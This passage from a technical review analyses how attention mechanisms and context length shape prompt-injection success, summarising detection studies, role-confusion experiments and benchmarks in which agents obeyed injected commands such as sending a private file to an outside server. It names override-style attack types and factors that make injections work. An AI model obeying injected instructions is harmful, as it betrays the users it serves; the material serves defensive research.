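where the plus sign replaces negative values by zero, and τ is whatever number makes the shares add up to one. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes softmax, and larger values of α set more tokens to zero. They prove that adding a token with a low enough logit leaves all the existing shares unchanged, which can't happen with softmax.

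For α = 1.5, the value they use, suppose one injected token's logit is Δ higher than those of n equal competitors. If Δ is at least 2, the injected token gets all the attention, however large n is. It gets half the attention at Δ = √2·(1 − 1/√n), which is 1.37 for 1,000 competitors and 1.41 for a million. Even at Δ = 1, its share falls only from 28% to 25% over that range. With softmax, it would fall from 0.3% to 0.0003%. The α-entmax and softmax thresholds aren't directly comparable, because a model trained with α-entmax may learn smaller logits.

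The number of weak competitors therefore hardly matters, but if longer texts contain tokens with ever higher logits, τ rises with them and can cut off a token that was above it before. To control this, Vasylenko and colleagues' ASEntmax adds a learned scaling factor that lets each head's attention become sharper or less sharp as the text grows.

They compared these methods with top-k attention, which applies softmax to only the k highest logits. With k = 32, an injected token among those 32 needs a lead of log 31, or 3.4 logits, over the other 31 to take half of the attention, at any text length. The first two result columns below come from small models, trained on 64-token sequences, that had to look up stored items. The last two come from 420-million-parameter models, trained on 2,048-token texts, that had to find a planted fact in irrelevant text.

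| Method | Look-up, 4,096 tokens | Look-up, 65,536 tokens | Planted fact, 8,000 tokens | Planted fact, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8% | 3.0% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Top-k (k = 32) | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |
| SSMax | 98.3% | 26.7% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
| α-entmax | 92.7% | 9.3% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| ASEntmax | 99.6% | 95.3% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

Vasylenko and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to exact zeros. Their results only partly support this, because SSMax, which has no zeros, did much better than plain α-entmax at the longest lengths. Combining zeros with learned scaling worked best. Zeros did clearly help in a task that required reversing a sequence. At twice the training length, accuracy was 86% for α-entmax, 98.7% for top-k, and 0% for both softmax and SSMax.

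Top-k's failure in the look-up task shows that a threshold independent of length isn't enough. A relevant token also has to be among the 32 that the head keeps, and in a long text many irrelevant tokens could displace it. The same would be true of an injected token.

Threshold differential attention sets its cut-off by the length of the text. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, compare queries and keys by cosine similarity and give weight only to tokens whose similarity exceeds

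β·√(2·log((n + 1)/κ) / d)

where n is here the number of visible tokens, d the number of entries in a key, β a learned scale and κ a constant. The highest similarity among random keys grows at about this rate. If irrelevant tokens behave like such random keys and β is large enough, the expected number that pass is therefore at most κ, however long the text. The method then computes a second set of weights from separate queries and keys and subtracts a fraction of it from the first, which cancels some of the remaining chance matches.

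With β and κ equal to 1 and 64 entries in each key, the cut-off is 0.46 at 1,000 tokens and 0.66 at a million. A token with a similarity of 0.6 passes the cut-off in shorter contexts but gets exactly zero attention beyond about 100,000 tokens. The method therefore protects very close matches in a long text but eventually discards moderately close ones.

Huang and colleagues trained models with 162 million parameters and hid a number in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. At the longest length, the new method found the number in 15 of 100 trials and softmax found it in 6. In a version with two hidden items, the new method scored 82% and softmax scored 0%. These results are hard to interpret because two items should be no easier to find than one, and the method's score with two items was higher at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000. They show that the method has an advantage over softmax in small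 models, but not how large the advantage is.

Nakanishi (2026), in *Screening Is Enough*, goes further and removes the competition between tokens. Screening computes the cosine similarity c of a query and a key and turns it into a relevance of

[max(1 − (1 − c)/r, 0)]²

where r is a learned width. With r = 0.5, a similarity of 0.8 gives a relevance of 0.36, and anything at or below 0.5 gives zero. The relevance values don't have to add up to one, so they don't depend on the other tokens or on the length of the text. Some screening units also reduce the relevance of distant tokens, but those with a large enough window leave it unchanged.

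In Nakanishi's main test, a model saw a shuffled list that paired letters with six-digit numbers and had to give the number for one letter. A 286-million-parameter model built around screening was right 98.3% of the time at its training length of 4,096 tokens, compared with 95.2% for a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer with YaRN. The screening model lost little accuracy as the context grew to 131,072 tokens, while the transformer lost more and more. Nakanishi also compared 12 attention mechanisms, including his own earlier method, SSMax, in otherwise matched models with 353 million parameters. Only screening combined low perplexity with reliable retrieval beyond the training length. He trained just one model per mechanism, so chance differences between runs could have affected the ranking.

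### Preserving a relevant token and preserving an injected one

All these methods aim to keep attention on a relevant token in a long text. Their formulas use logits or similarities and don't account for who wrote a token, so they should also preserve attention on an injected token that matches the query as well as a relevant one. This is an inference from the formulas. The retrieval tests described here don't show whether injections benefit in practice, because they plant something the model is supposed to find rather than an instruction it should ignore.

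Rescaling also changes relative capture. With ordinary softmax, filler cancels from the ratio between the injection's share and the instruction's. If a factor c multiplies all the logits, the ratio becomes

(k/m)·exp[c·(Δ_inj − Δ_ins)]

When c grows with the length of the text, filler no longer cancels out of the ratio between two groups' attention, and adding filler shifts that ratio toward the group with the higher logits. In the earlier example, a 50-token instruction had a logit advantage of 6 over filler and a 20-token injection had an advantage of 8. If these are the values before rescaling and the model applies Qwen's rule with a training window of 8,192 tokens, c is about 1.53 with a million filler tokens. The rule raises the injection's share of attention from 5.5% to 74% and the instruction's from 1.9% to 8.6%. The injection gets 8.6 times as much attention as the instruction, compared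 with 3 times without the rule.

The rule would help the instruction in the same way if the instruction had the higher logits. If an injection gets more attention than the instruction only because it has more tokens, the rule can also shift the larger share back to the instruction. Without rescaling, a 200-token injection with an advantage of 5 gets about 1.5 times as much attention as the 50-token instruction, but 0.86 times as much when c is 1.53.

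With α-entmax, a small logit lead can reduce the attention on other tokens to exactly zero. If α = 1.5 and all 20 injected tokens have logits at least 0.45 above everything else in the context, the instruction gets no attention. With softmax and the same lead, the longer instruction would still get 61% of the two groups' combined attention. An instruction with a large enough lead under α-entmax could likewise reduce the injection's attention to zero.

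Under screening, unlike softmax attention, an injection can't reduce the relevance of the instruction's tokens. The instruction and the injection both contribute to the output, and filler with zero relevance adds nothing, so adding more of it doesn't weaken the injection. The instruction could still lose influence because screening limits the length of the combined output vector. If the injected tokens add a great deal to that vector, the instruction accounts for a smaller part of it.

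Sharper attention doesn't ensure that the right token receives the most weight. Veličković and colleagues argue against setting a trained model's temperature to zero because an incorrect item may have the highest logit, especially in larger sets, and would then receive all the attention. Liu and colleagues show in a simplified model that attention restricted to a single token can put all its weight on the wrong one.

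To test this directly, researchers could train models that differ only in their attention mechanism and give each the same injected instructions in texts of increasing length. They would have to record both how often each model follows the injection and how often it still completes the user's task, because a mechanism that preserves both the user's instruction and the injected one could raise either rate.

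## From attention share to what the model does

The formulas above give the share of attention that an injection receives. The model's output also depends on the injected tokens' value vectors and on how the model combines its heads and layers. An injection can receive most of one head's attention without changing the answer, or change it with only a modest share in heads that strongly affect the answer.

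### Weight times value

A head weights each token's value vector by its attention share, so a token with 60% of the attention and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06. A token with 20% of the attention and a value vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.2, more than three times as long.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both factors in BERT, an early transformer with 144 attention heads, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Separator tokens, which mark the ends of paragraphs, drew very large attention shares but contributed little to the heads' outputs. Their value vectors tended to be short where their attention shares were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Separators behave much like attention sinks, and their short value vectors explain how a token can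 draw so much attention while adding so little content.

Value vectors can be added to the earlier comparison between an injection and the instruction. If the vectors within each group point in the same direction and have lengths v_inj and v_ins, the ratio between the two groups' contributions is

(k/m)·exp(Δ_inj − Δ_ins)·(v_inj/v_ins)

A tenfold difference in value-vector length therefore has the same effect as a difference of 2.3 logits. In BERT, lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, equivalent to about 0.2 logits. With so little variation, the value vectors of an injection made of ordinary words would have little effect on its influence. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that more common words had shorter vectors, so the articles and commas in an injection would matter even less than expected from their attention weights. BERT processes text in both directions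 and doesn't generate it, so the figures may differ in the models that attackers target.

A value vector's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a short one can have a large effect if later layers respond to its direction.

Each layer adds its heads' outputs to the token's vector, so the final vector is the sum of contributions from every layer. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads. If an injection lowered the instruction's share of attention from 80% to 10% in three of them and left the rest unchanged, its average share across all heads would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. The model's behaviour could still change completely if those three heads were the ones that carry the instruction to the last token.

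*Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) reports such averages for injections in student answers that a language model grades. In Qwen3-4B, attention to the grading rubric fell by only about 0.001 when the answer contained an injection, and the injected text received more attention than the rubric. With a defensive instruction, the rubric again received more attention than the injected text. But of the several defensive instructions tested, those that drew more attention didn't always suppress the attack better.

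### Finding the heads that matter

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) searched for the heads that respond most clearly to an injection. For each head, they added up the attention from the last token of the prompt to the original instruction. In some heads of Llama 3 8B, mainly in the early and middle layers, this total was much lower when the data contained an injection, and the attention moved to the injected instruction. They call this shift the distraction effect and the heads that reliably show it "important heads".

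To select these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a basic injection at the end. The trusted instruction told the model to say a random word. Each head then has 30 attention totals for clean data and 30 for attacked data, with means μ and standard deviations σ. A head counts as important if

μ_clean − μ_attacked > 4·(σ_clean + σ_attacked)

Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B, or roughly three, passed this test. The detector averages the instruction's attention over the important heads to get a "focus score" and flags the prompt if the score is below a threshold. It needs no extra run of the model, but it needs the attention weights, which developers of closed models don't normally release.

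Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2, Phi-3, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Attention Tracker scored 0.99 to 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark built on the formal definition of prompt injection described earlier, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a set of short prompts from the company deepset. Two detectors that other companies trained on known attacks each did well on only one dataset. Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.75 on the deepset prompts, while Protect AI's detector scored 0.69 and 0.90.

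The choice of heads made a large difference to the score. On the deepset prompts, Llama 3 scored 0.869 with only 0.1% of heads, 0.986 with the selected 0.3% and 0.821 with all heads. Averaging over all heads can therefore hide much of an injection's effect on attention.

Hung and colleagues also compared several types of attack and found that the more successful types left less total attention on the instruction. This is weak evidence that the loss of attention causes attacks to succeed. The comparison has only one data point per type, and one type combines the wording of three others, so its extra tokens would take attention from the instruction even if they had no effect on the answer.

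### Attention Tracker in agents

In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (October 2026), Kawasaki and Lee tested the method on agents, where injections arrive inside tool output. They used the same five models and corrected an error in the original code that had misplaced the boundary between instruction and data for some models. On the deepset prompts, the average AUROC was 0.97, close to the original result. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of multi-step tasks such as banking and workplace messaging, the average was 0.57. Qwen2's AUROC there was 0.39, so the detector usually ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than attacked ones.

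They also tried selecting the heads using data from each benchmark instead of the 30 synthetic sentences, and they built an alternative called AttnDA. AttnDA weights every head by how well it separates clean from attacked prompts, and it can use heads in which the instruction gains attention under attack. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models. InjecAgent is a benchmark of single tool calls, and LLMail-Inject contains attacks on a simulated email assistant.

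| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic sentences | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, synthetic sentences | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Part of the failure on AgentDojo may follow from the formula for the focus score. Kawasaki and Lee point out that the public code doesn't use the instruction's share of all attention, as the original paper states, but

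focus = instruction's attention / (instruction's attention + data's attention)

A sink outside both parts cancels out of this fraction, but harmless data tokens don't, so a long document lowers the score even when it contains no injection. Suppose a 50-token instruction has a logit advantage of 3 over ordinary data tokens and a 20-token injection has an advantage of 5. With 100 ordinary data tokens, the focus score is 0.91 without the injection and 0.25 with it. With 5,000 data tokens, the score is 0.17 without the injection and 0.11 with it. Ordinary differences between documents could easily hide a gap this small, and a threshold that works on short prompts would also flag every long one. Hung and colleagues found that longer data lowered the score only slightly, but AgentDojo's prompts are much longer than deepset's, and the scores for AgentDojo's clean and attacked prompts largely overlap.

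With fixed logits, an added injection can only lower the focus score, so dilution can't explain why 41.7% of the heads in Qwen2 gave the instruction a larger fraction of the attention in AgentDojo's attacked prompts than in its clean ones. In those heads, the injection may have changed the logits, or the clean and attacked prompts may have differed in some other way. Some of these increases are probably noise, since Kawasaki and Lee could test only 51 AgentDojo samples, and when they resampled the data, the direction of the change was unstable in about a quarter of the heads.

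AttnDA's score of 0.94 shows that attention carries information about injections in agents, but the score on AgentDojo fell to 0.65 or less when the training data came from other datasets. In Qwen2, the head weights that AttnDA learned on AgentDojo were almost entirely different from those it learned on the other datasets. This contradicts the original claim that the same heads are important for every kind of data.

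### Attention in successful and failed attacks

An injection can be present without having any effect, so a signal that detects injections doesn't necessarily detect whether the model followed them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) compared five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each model received 2,000 prompts with an injection in external content, and another language model judged whether the answer had carried out the injection. Qwen's answer did so in 800 cases and Gemma's in 569. The table gives each signal's AUROC against the same 1,000 clean prompts.

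| What the method reads | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moving from the task to the external content (Attention Tracker) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Signs, just before the answer, that an agent has read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Resemblance of the external content to a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
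| Attack-related concepts in the model's internal states | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Any difference between clean and injected prompts (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting successful attacks and among the weakest at detecting failed ones. PIShield, a classifier trained to recognise that an injection is present, showed the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model may represent a blatant injection very clearly and reject it for that reason, whereas attention measures how much the external content is influencing the answer.

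The average scores can be converted into the terms used for relative capture. Of the attention that Qwen's selected heads gave to either the task or the external content, the content received 48% in failed attacks and 81% in successful ones. The ratio of content to task was therefore 0.9 in failed attacks and 4.2 in successful ones, a difference that would take about 1.5 extra logits in a single head. On Gemma the shares were 52% and 77%, a difference of about 1.1 logits. The content includes harmless text as well as the injection, so these figures don't measure the injection's own advantage. But external content can receive slightly more attention than the task without the model obeying the injection, as happened on average in Gemma's failed attacks.

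The way the attacks were collected could exaggerate the difference. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, and the added text could itself draw attention. The strengthened versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, so they can explain little of the difference on Qwen. Successful and failed attacks may also differ in length, wording or source.

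The link between attention and attack success has held up best of the original claims about Attention Tracker. The evidence now comes from individual attacks in newer models instead of averages for a few attack types. The near-perfect detection scores hold for short prompts like those in the original tests, but not for AgentDojo or failed attacks. Over all 2,000 attacks, the method scored only 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma.

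### Whether attention causes compliance

These results are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. In the middle layers, the last token's query already contains information computed by the lower layers. If those layers represent the injection as the current task, the query may match the injected tokens better as a result. The extra attention would then be an effect of earlier processing that had already made the model more likely to follow the injection.

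To learn how attention share affects behaviour, researchers have to change the attention and observe the outcome. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added constants to the attention logits of injected text in one open-weight model. This changed the model's behaviour in at most 36% of successful attacks and 47% of failed ones, and the paper describes the transition as sharp. Attention shares change smoothly with the logits, but behaviour can change abruptly because the model must choose one word or tool call over another.

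*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports a counterexample to the simple rule that more attention means more influence. Its experiments put a false topic directly into a model's internal vectors, while the prompt named the true topic in plain text. The model paid heightened attention to the true topic but wrote about the false one. Removing that attention made no difference, and the false topic still appeared in every answer. Without the injection, removing attention to the true topic sent the model off task. Because this kind of injection bypasses the prompt, the results don't show how often the same thing happens with injected text.

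Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the layers that control whether a model complies with an attack. They had five models act as customer service agents and answer 300 queries, many of which contained attacks. When a model complied with an attack, they reran the query and replaced the last prompt token's vector at one layer with the average vector from runs in which the model had resisted. If the model then resisted, that layer had some control over the outcome.

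In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a simple classifier could tell whether a prompt contained an attack with at least 80% accuracy from the first layer onwards. But replacing the last token's vector had little effect before layer 19. At layer 24, it made the model resist the attack in 90.5% of cases. Replacing only that layer's attention output made the model resist in 21.4% of cases, as did replacing only its feedforward output. By layer 24, the earlier layers had written most of the relevant information into the last token's vector.

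Attention in the earlier layers may still be important, because information about the injected text can reach the last token only through attention, either directly or by way of other tokens. Wen and colleagues changed only the last token, so the injected tokens remained in the context and heads in later layers could attend to them again. That may be why early replacements had so little effect. The results do show that attention shares in a single late layer do little to explain why the model complied.

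The effect was also much weaker outside this setting. On attacks with more varied wording, replacement at the best layer changed the outcome in only about 12% of cases. In a test of 600 indirect injections, the average from resisting runs worked in 43.3% of cases, as did a random vector of the same length. A cleaner average from direct attacks worked in 95.5% of cases in a smaller test of 44 compliant runs. In agents, no single-token replacement controlled what the model did.

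### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, give a different explanation for why injections work. Developers tag each part of a prompt as a system message, a user's message, the model's own reasoning or answer, or tool output. A model should follow the user's commands and treat tool output only as information. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, so a command in a web page can gain a user's authority because it is written like a user's command.

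To measure this, they placed identical copies of ordinary web text inside each kind of tag and trained a linear classifier to predict the tag from each token's internal vector. Since the text was the same in every copy, the classifier had to learn how the tags changed the vectors. They call the probability it assigns to the user role a token's "Userness". They then applied the classifier to 200 real conversations in four models. When they moved text written by users into tool tags, its Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%.

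To test agents, Ye and colleagues used a single command to send a private file to an outside server. They put the command in 212 templates that varied the text around it, then hid the result in web pages that the agent had to summarise. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. They measured Userness only on the command's tokens, and the command's wording never changed. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role that the template claimed for the command.

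A second experiment used injected text that resembles a model's own reasoning. Rewriting the text in a different style while keeping the same argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. The average probability that the classifier assigned to the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%.

This shows that the wording of an injection affects both the perceived role and the success rate. It doesn't prove that one causes the other, because Ye and colleagues changed the text rather than the internal representation of the role. A different style or template also changes the tokens' keys and values in ways unrelated to role, which could directly raise or lower the attention they receive.

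### How role confusion could raise the logit advantage

The two explanations describe different steps, so they needn't compete. Suppose a head has learned to attend to the user's commands. If injected tokens look like user text internally, their keys should match that head's queries better. Let u be the direction in the model's vectors that separates user text from tool text, and suppose the injected token's vector moves a distance r along it. Multiplying by the key matrix W_K carries this movement into the key, and the logit changes by

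r·(query · W_K u)/√d

This derivation leaves out positional encoding and the normalisation that many models apply before attention. In a head where the product is positive, role confusion raises the injection's logit advantage. The role classifier's log-odds of "user" over "tool" also change in proportion to r at the layer it reads. The logit advantage should therefore rise linearly with those log-odds if nothing else about the token or the query changes, which can be tested by recording both quantities. A head with a negative product would attend less to the injection as its Userness increased.

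Role confusion could also increase an injection's influence through the value vectors, without changing its share of attention. The content the head passed on would now identify the injected tokens as a user's command, and later layers would treat them as one.

The existing comparisons don't settle which of these happens. In Gupta and Tembey's test, the attention score separated successful attacks from clean prompts better than the role score did. That would be expected if role confusion were an earlier cause of the attention, because other causes could also affect the attention. But Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to a system message, while Ye and colleagues measured resemblance to a user's message in their agent tests. In the prompt-leaking experiments described earlier, the attacker's and the defender's keys differed only slightly, but even a slight difference can matter if it lies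 along the query's direction.

Researchers could first measure Userness and logit advantage for the same injections and check whether Userness still predicts success among those with a similar advantage. If it doesn't, role confusion probably acts through attention. This would still be a correlation, so they could then edit the injected tokens' vectors without changing the text, moving them along the user direction when the model computes keys but not when it computes values, or the reverse. They could also add a constant to the logits of text with low Userness.

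| Change to the injected tokens | Expected result if role confusion acts through logits | Expected result if it acts through values |
|---|---|---|
| Higher Userness in the keys only | more attention, more success | little change in success |
| Higher Userness in the values only | little change in success | same attention in that layer, more success |
| Higher logits, Userness unchanged | more success | little change in success |

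Success in both of the first two rows would mean role confusion works in both ways. The edits would need to cover several layers, because an unedited layer could restore the original role from the surrounding text. They would also need a control that moves the vectors equally far in a random direction. In Wen and colleagues' test of 600 indirect injections, a random vector changed the outcome as often as the intended one.

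## What tests show about context length and injection success

In the earlier example of a 50-token instruction and a 20-token injection, adding filler lowers both shares of attention, but the injection still gets about three times as much attention as the instruction. Adding filler to a prompt can therefore help distinguish two explanations of why injections succeed. If success depends on the injection's share of all attention, attacks should fail more often as the context grows. If it depends on the ratio of the injection's share to the instruction's, length alone should not affect the success rate.

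Rescaling logits with context length complicates both predictions, because adding filler then also shifts attention towards the tokens with the highest logits. The table assumes that nothing else changes the logits.

| Change to the prompt | If success depends on share of all attention | If success depends on ratio to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| More filler | falls | stays the same |
| More filler, with rescaled logits | rises or falls, depending on the injection's lead over filler | rises or falls, depending on whether injection or instruction has higher logits |
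| A longer trusted instruction | falls | falls |
| A longer injection | rises | rises |

To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs to change only the amount of filler, but many also change the instruction, the injection or their positions. It also needs attacks that succeed only some of the time. If an attack nearly always works in a short text, the injection's share of attention could fall a long way before the success rate changed.

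### The same questions in short and long texts

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) come closest to a controlled test in *MINE*. They took 694 passages from Inj-SQuAD, a question-answering dataset with injected instructions, and made a long version of each. A language model expanded the text before and after the sentence that contained the answer, without giving the answer away. The long versions average 4,032 words, while earlier tests typically used 100 to 300. An attack succeeds if the model produces the output the attacker wanted. The table gives success rates without any defence, first for the short version and then for the long one.

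| Type of injection | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 79.4% → 78.7% | 37.2% → 38.5% | 57.6% → 51.0% |
| Instruction set off by formatting characters | 83.6% → 89.1% | 43.4% → 58.4% | 58.5% → 57.4% |
| Request to ignore earlier instructions | 90.6% → 89.5% | 77.4% → 85.0% | 76.2% → 72.2% |
| Imitation of a new conversation turn | 94.5% → 88.3% | 96.7% → 97.4% | 91.5% → 87.3% |
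| Gradual change of topic | 87.9% → 91.5% | 97.8% → 98.4% | 98.6% → 99.4% |
| Average | 87.2% → 87.4% | 70.5% → 75.5% | 76.5% → 73.5% |

Success rose in eight of the fifteen comparisons and fell in seven. Some changes are too large to be chance, such as the rise of 15 points on Llama 70B and the fall of 6.6 points on Qwen for the plain instruction, but the averages hardly changed.

If success depended simply on the injection's absolute share of attention, it would have fallen sharply. If the short passages have about 200 words, the filler grew about twentyfold, which at fixed logits lowers the log-odds of the injection's share by 3.0. With a sink that held 83% of the attention in the short text, the log-odds would fall by 1.4. If an attack succeeds when it captures one decisive head, and its logit advantage varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier examples,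 a success rate of 37% would fall to about 3% without the sink and 15% with it. The plain instruction's success rate on Llama 70B instead stayed at 38%.

This calculation doesn't rule out absolute capture altogether. A very sharp head might give the injection nearly all its attention on some prompts and almost none on others, regardless of context length. The success rate would then measure how often the head responds to the injection, and a twentyfold increase in filler would barely change that rate.

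As the passages got longer, the share of correct answers to the user's question without a defence fell from 23% to 9% on Llama 3B and from 39% to 30% on Llama 70B, but rose from 29% to 31% on Qwen. For the plain instruction on the 3B model, accuracy and attack success in the short passages add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the outputs both answered the question and obeyed the injection. A simple contest between two attention shares doesn't allow for a model following both instructions. Lost attention to the question could explain the fall in accuracy, but a longer passage also makes the answer harder to find. Phan and colleagues report accuracy without any injection only for the short passages (92.5% on Llama 70B), so the two effects can't be separated.

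They also don't say where they placed these injections. If the injection came at the end of both versions, the extra text moved the question further from the answer but left the injection at the same distance. In a separate test with an injection near each end, success on Llama 70B rose from 90.2% to 98.9%. A warning in the prompt to ignore instructions in the data became much less effective on that model, where success rose from 43% to 81%, but success on Qwen stayed near 71%. The ratio explanation with fixed logits predicts neither the rise on Llama nor the difference between the models.

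### Longer documents and different positions

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in research papers, résumés, code changes and email threads that were thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long. The injections in papers, résumés and code changes were meant to influence the model's decision, for example by demanding a high rating for a paper. Those in email threads were meant to make the model include an attacker's link in its summary. Unless otherwise stated, the results here are for Llama 3.1 8B and an injection written as if it came from someone in authority.

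To isolate length, they gave the model either a paper's abstract, the abstract and two sections, or the full paper. The attack's success rates were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.98. The last figure needs correcting, because it matches the average over all four document types, and the result reported elsewhere for paper review is 1.00. With either figure, success didn't fall as length increased. This is weaker evidence against the absolute-share explanation than the paired passages, because the attack was already close to its maximum success rate with the abstract alone. If the injection had 99.5% of a decisive head's attention with only the abstract, it would still have about 87% after a thirtyfold increase in competing tokens.

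The injection success rate had more room to change in a version of the model trained to resist injections, where it rose from 0.00 with the abstract to 0.78 with the full paper (again apparently an average over the four document types). Dispersion of the injection's own attention can't explain an increase. Liu and colleagues suggest that long text may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, or that positions may change the balance between the two instructions, but say they can't identify the mechanism from their data.

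They also moved the injection within documents of unchanged length.

| Document | Injection near the front | In the middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Résumé | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Email thread | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Code change | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

In code review, moving the injection from the first line to the last raised success by 34 points, more than any effect of length on an undefended model in either benchmark. In a prompt that begins with the instruction, this move takes the injection further from the instruction and nearer to the answer. But distance from the answer can't fully explain the increase, because nearly all of it came between the front and the middle. The first line of a code file may be a special case, because readers expect a title or a licence notice there. The differences for email are small enough to be due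 to chance, with 100 documents per condition.

An experiment that lengthens a document without controlling position could measure the effect of position instead of length. For example, if an injection is at the end of a document, adding text after it puts the injection in the middle and further from the answer.

Comparing the attacks in the benchmark also gives a rough check on the effect of injection length. For paper review, the authority message has about 130 words and the plain instruction has 11. With equal logits, the extra length increases total attention to the injection as much as adding 2.5 to each of the short message's logits would. On GPT-4o, success was 0.82 with the long message and 0.48 with the short one. Both explanations predict an increase, but the long message also claims authority and threatens consequences, so its wording could account for the whole difference.

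These weaknesses also appear in a newer model, GPT-5.6, where the same authority message succeeded in 61% of cases, averaged over the four document types. Without any injection, the model gave the desired output in 8% of cases.

### Agents that read several sources

An agent's context grows with each tool result. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) placed an injection in the result of one of the first five tools that an agent might call. "Depth" here means the tool's position in the call order, not the number of layers in the model. The agent used GPT-4o-mini and attempted 20 tasks at each depth.

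| Depth of the injection | Successful attacks out of 20 | Runs counted as reaching the injection | Success among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Most of the fall from 60% to zero occurred because the agent never opened the later sources in most runs, rather than because of dilution. Every task needed at most three tools, and the agent could often finish after one.

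Success also fell among the runs that reached the injection. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results may establish the task and make a later injection easier to dismiss, but there were too few runs to support a strong conclusion. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such a difference would be by chance, gives p ≈ 0.18 for depth 1 against depth 3, and p ≈ 0.05 for depth 1 against all deeper runs. Rashidi also counted a run as reaching the injection if the agent had made enough tool calls, without checking which tools it had called. In one of the two successes at depth 3, the agent had called the injected tool first. Other runs could have been counted as resisting an injection the agent never saw.

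Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, avoid this problem by counting success only among injections that appeared in text the agent retrieved. They put identical instructions in different places that an agent would visit during coding, office work and other tasks. For GPT-5.4, they compared success with the length of 15 existing files in the coding projects. Injections succeeded somewhat less often in longer files, with a rank correlation of −0.34, but the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22).

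With only fifteen files, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.73 to 0.21, so the data are compatible with a strong decline, no relationship or a slight increase. The files differ in type as well as length. A file is also only part of an agent's context, so doubling its length may add little to the total number of competing tokens.

The length of the whole task had a clearer effect. In coding tasks made of one exercise, 23.8% of the injections that the agent read succeeded, compared with 12.2% in tasks of two or three exercises and 10.7% in tasks of four or five. This drop fits both the absolute-share and the ratio explanations, because each added exercise brings more trusted instructions as well as more filler. If the trusted instructions triple in length at the same logits, the ratio of the injection's attention to theirs falls to a third. The agent also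 has more legitimate work left to do in longer tasks, which could affect the success rate for reasons unrelated to attention.

Guo and colleagues tested reading order separately by running one office task with four sources in all 24 possible orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. The injection succeeded in 6.8% of runs when the agent read the injected source first, and in 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it read that source second, third and fourth. The confidence intervals overlap, so this experiment doesn't reproduce Rashidi's steep decline, but success was low throughout and the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

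An injection's position within a source had some effect. In tests of GPT-4o with tools, injections succeeded 39.5% of the time at the start of a source, 40.1% in the middle and 51.2% at the end. For GPT-5.4 in coding tasks, all three rates were between 11% and 13%. The kind of source mattered more: GPT-5.4 followed an instruction in a project's documentation files 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect. They inferred it from behaviour and didn't measure how the model represents trust, so the cause could be higher logits, role confusion or something else. Whatever the cause, a comparison of long and short sources has to use sources of the same kind.

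### Dispersion at a million tokens

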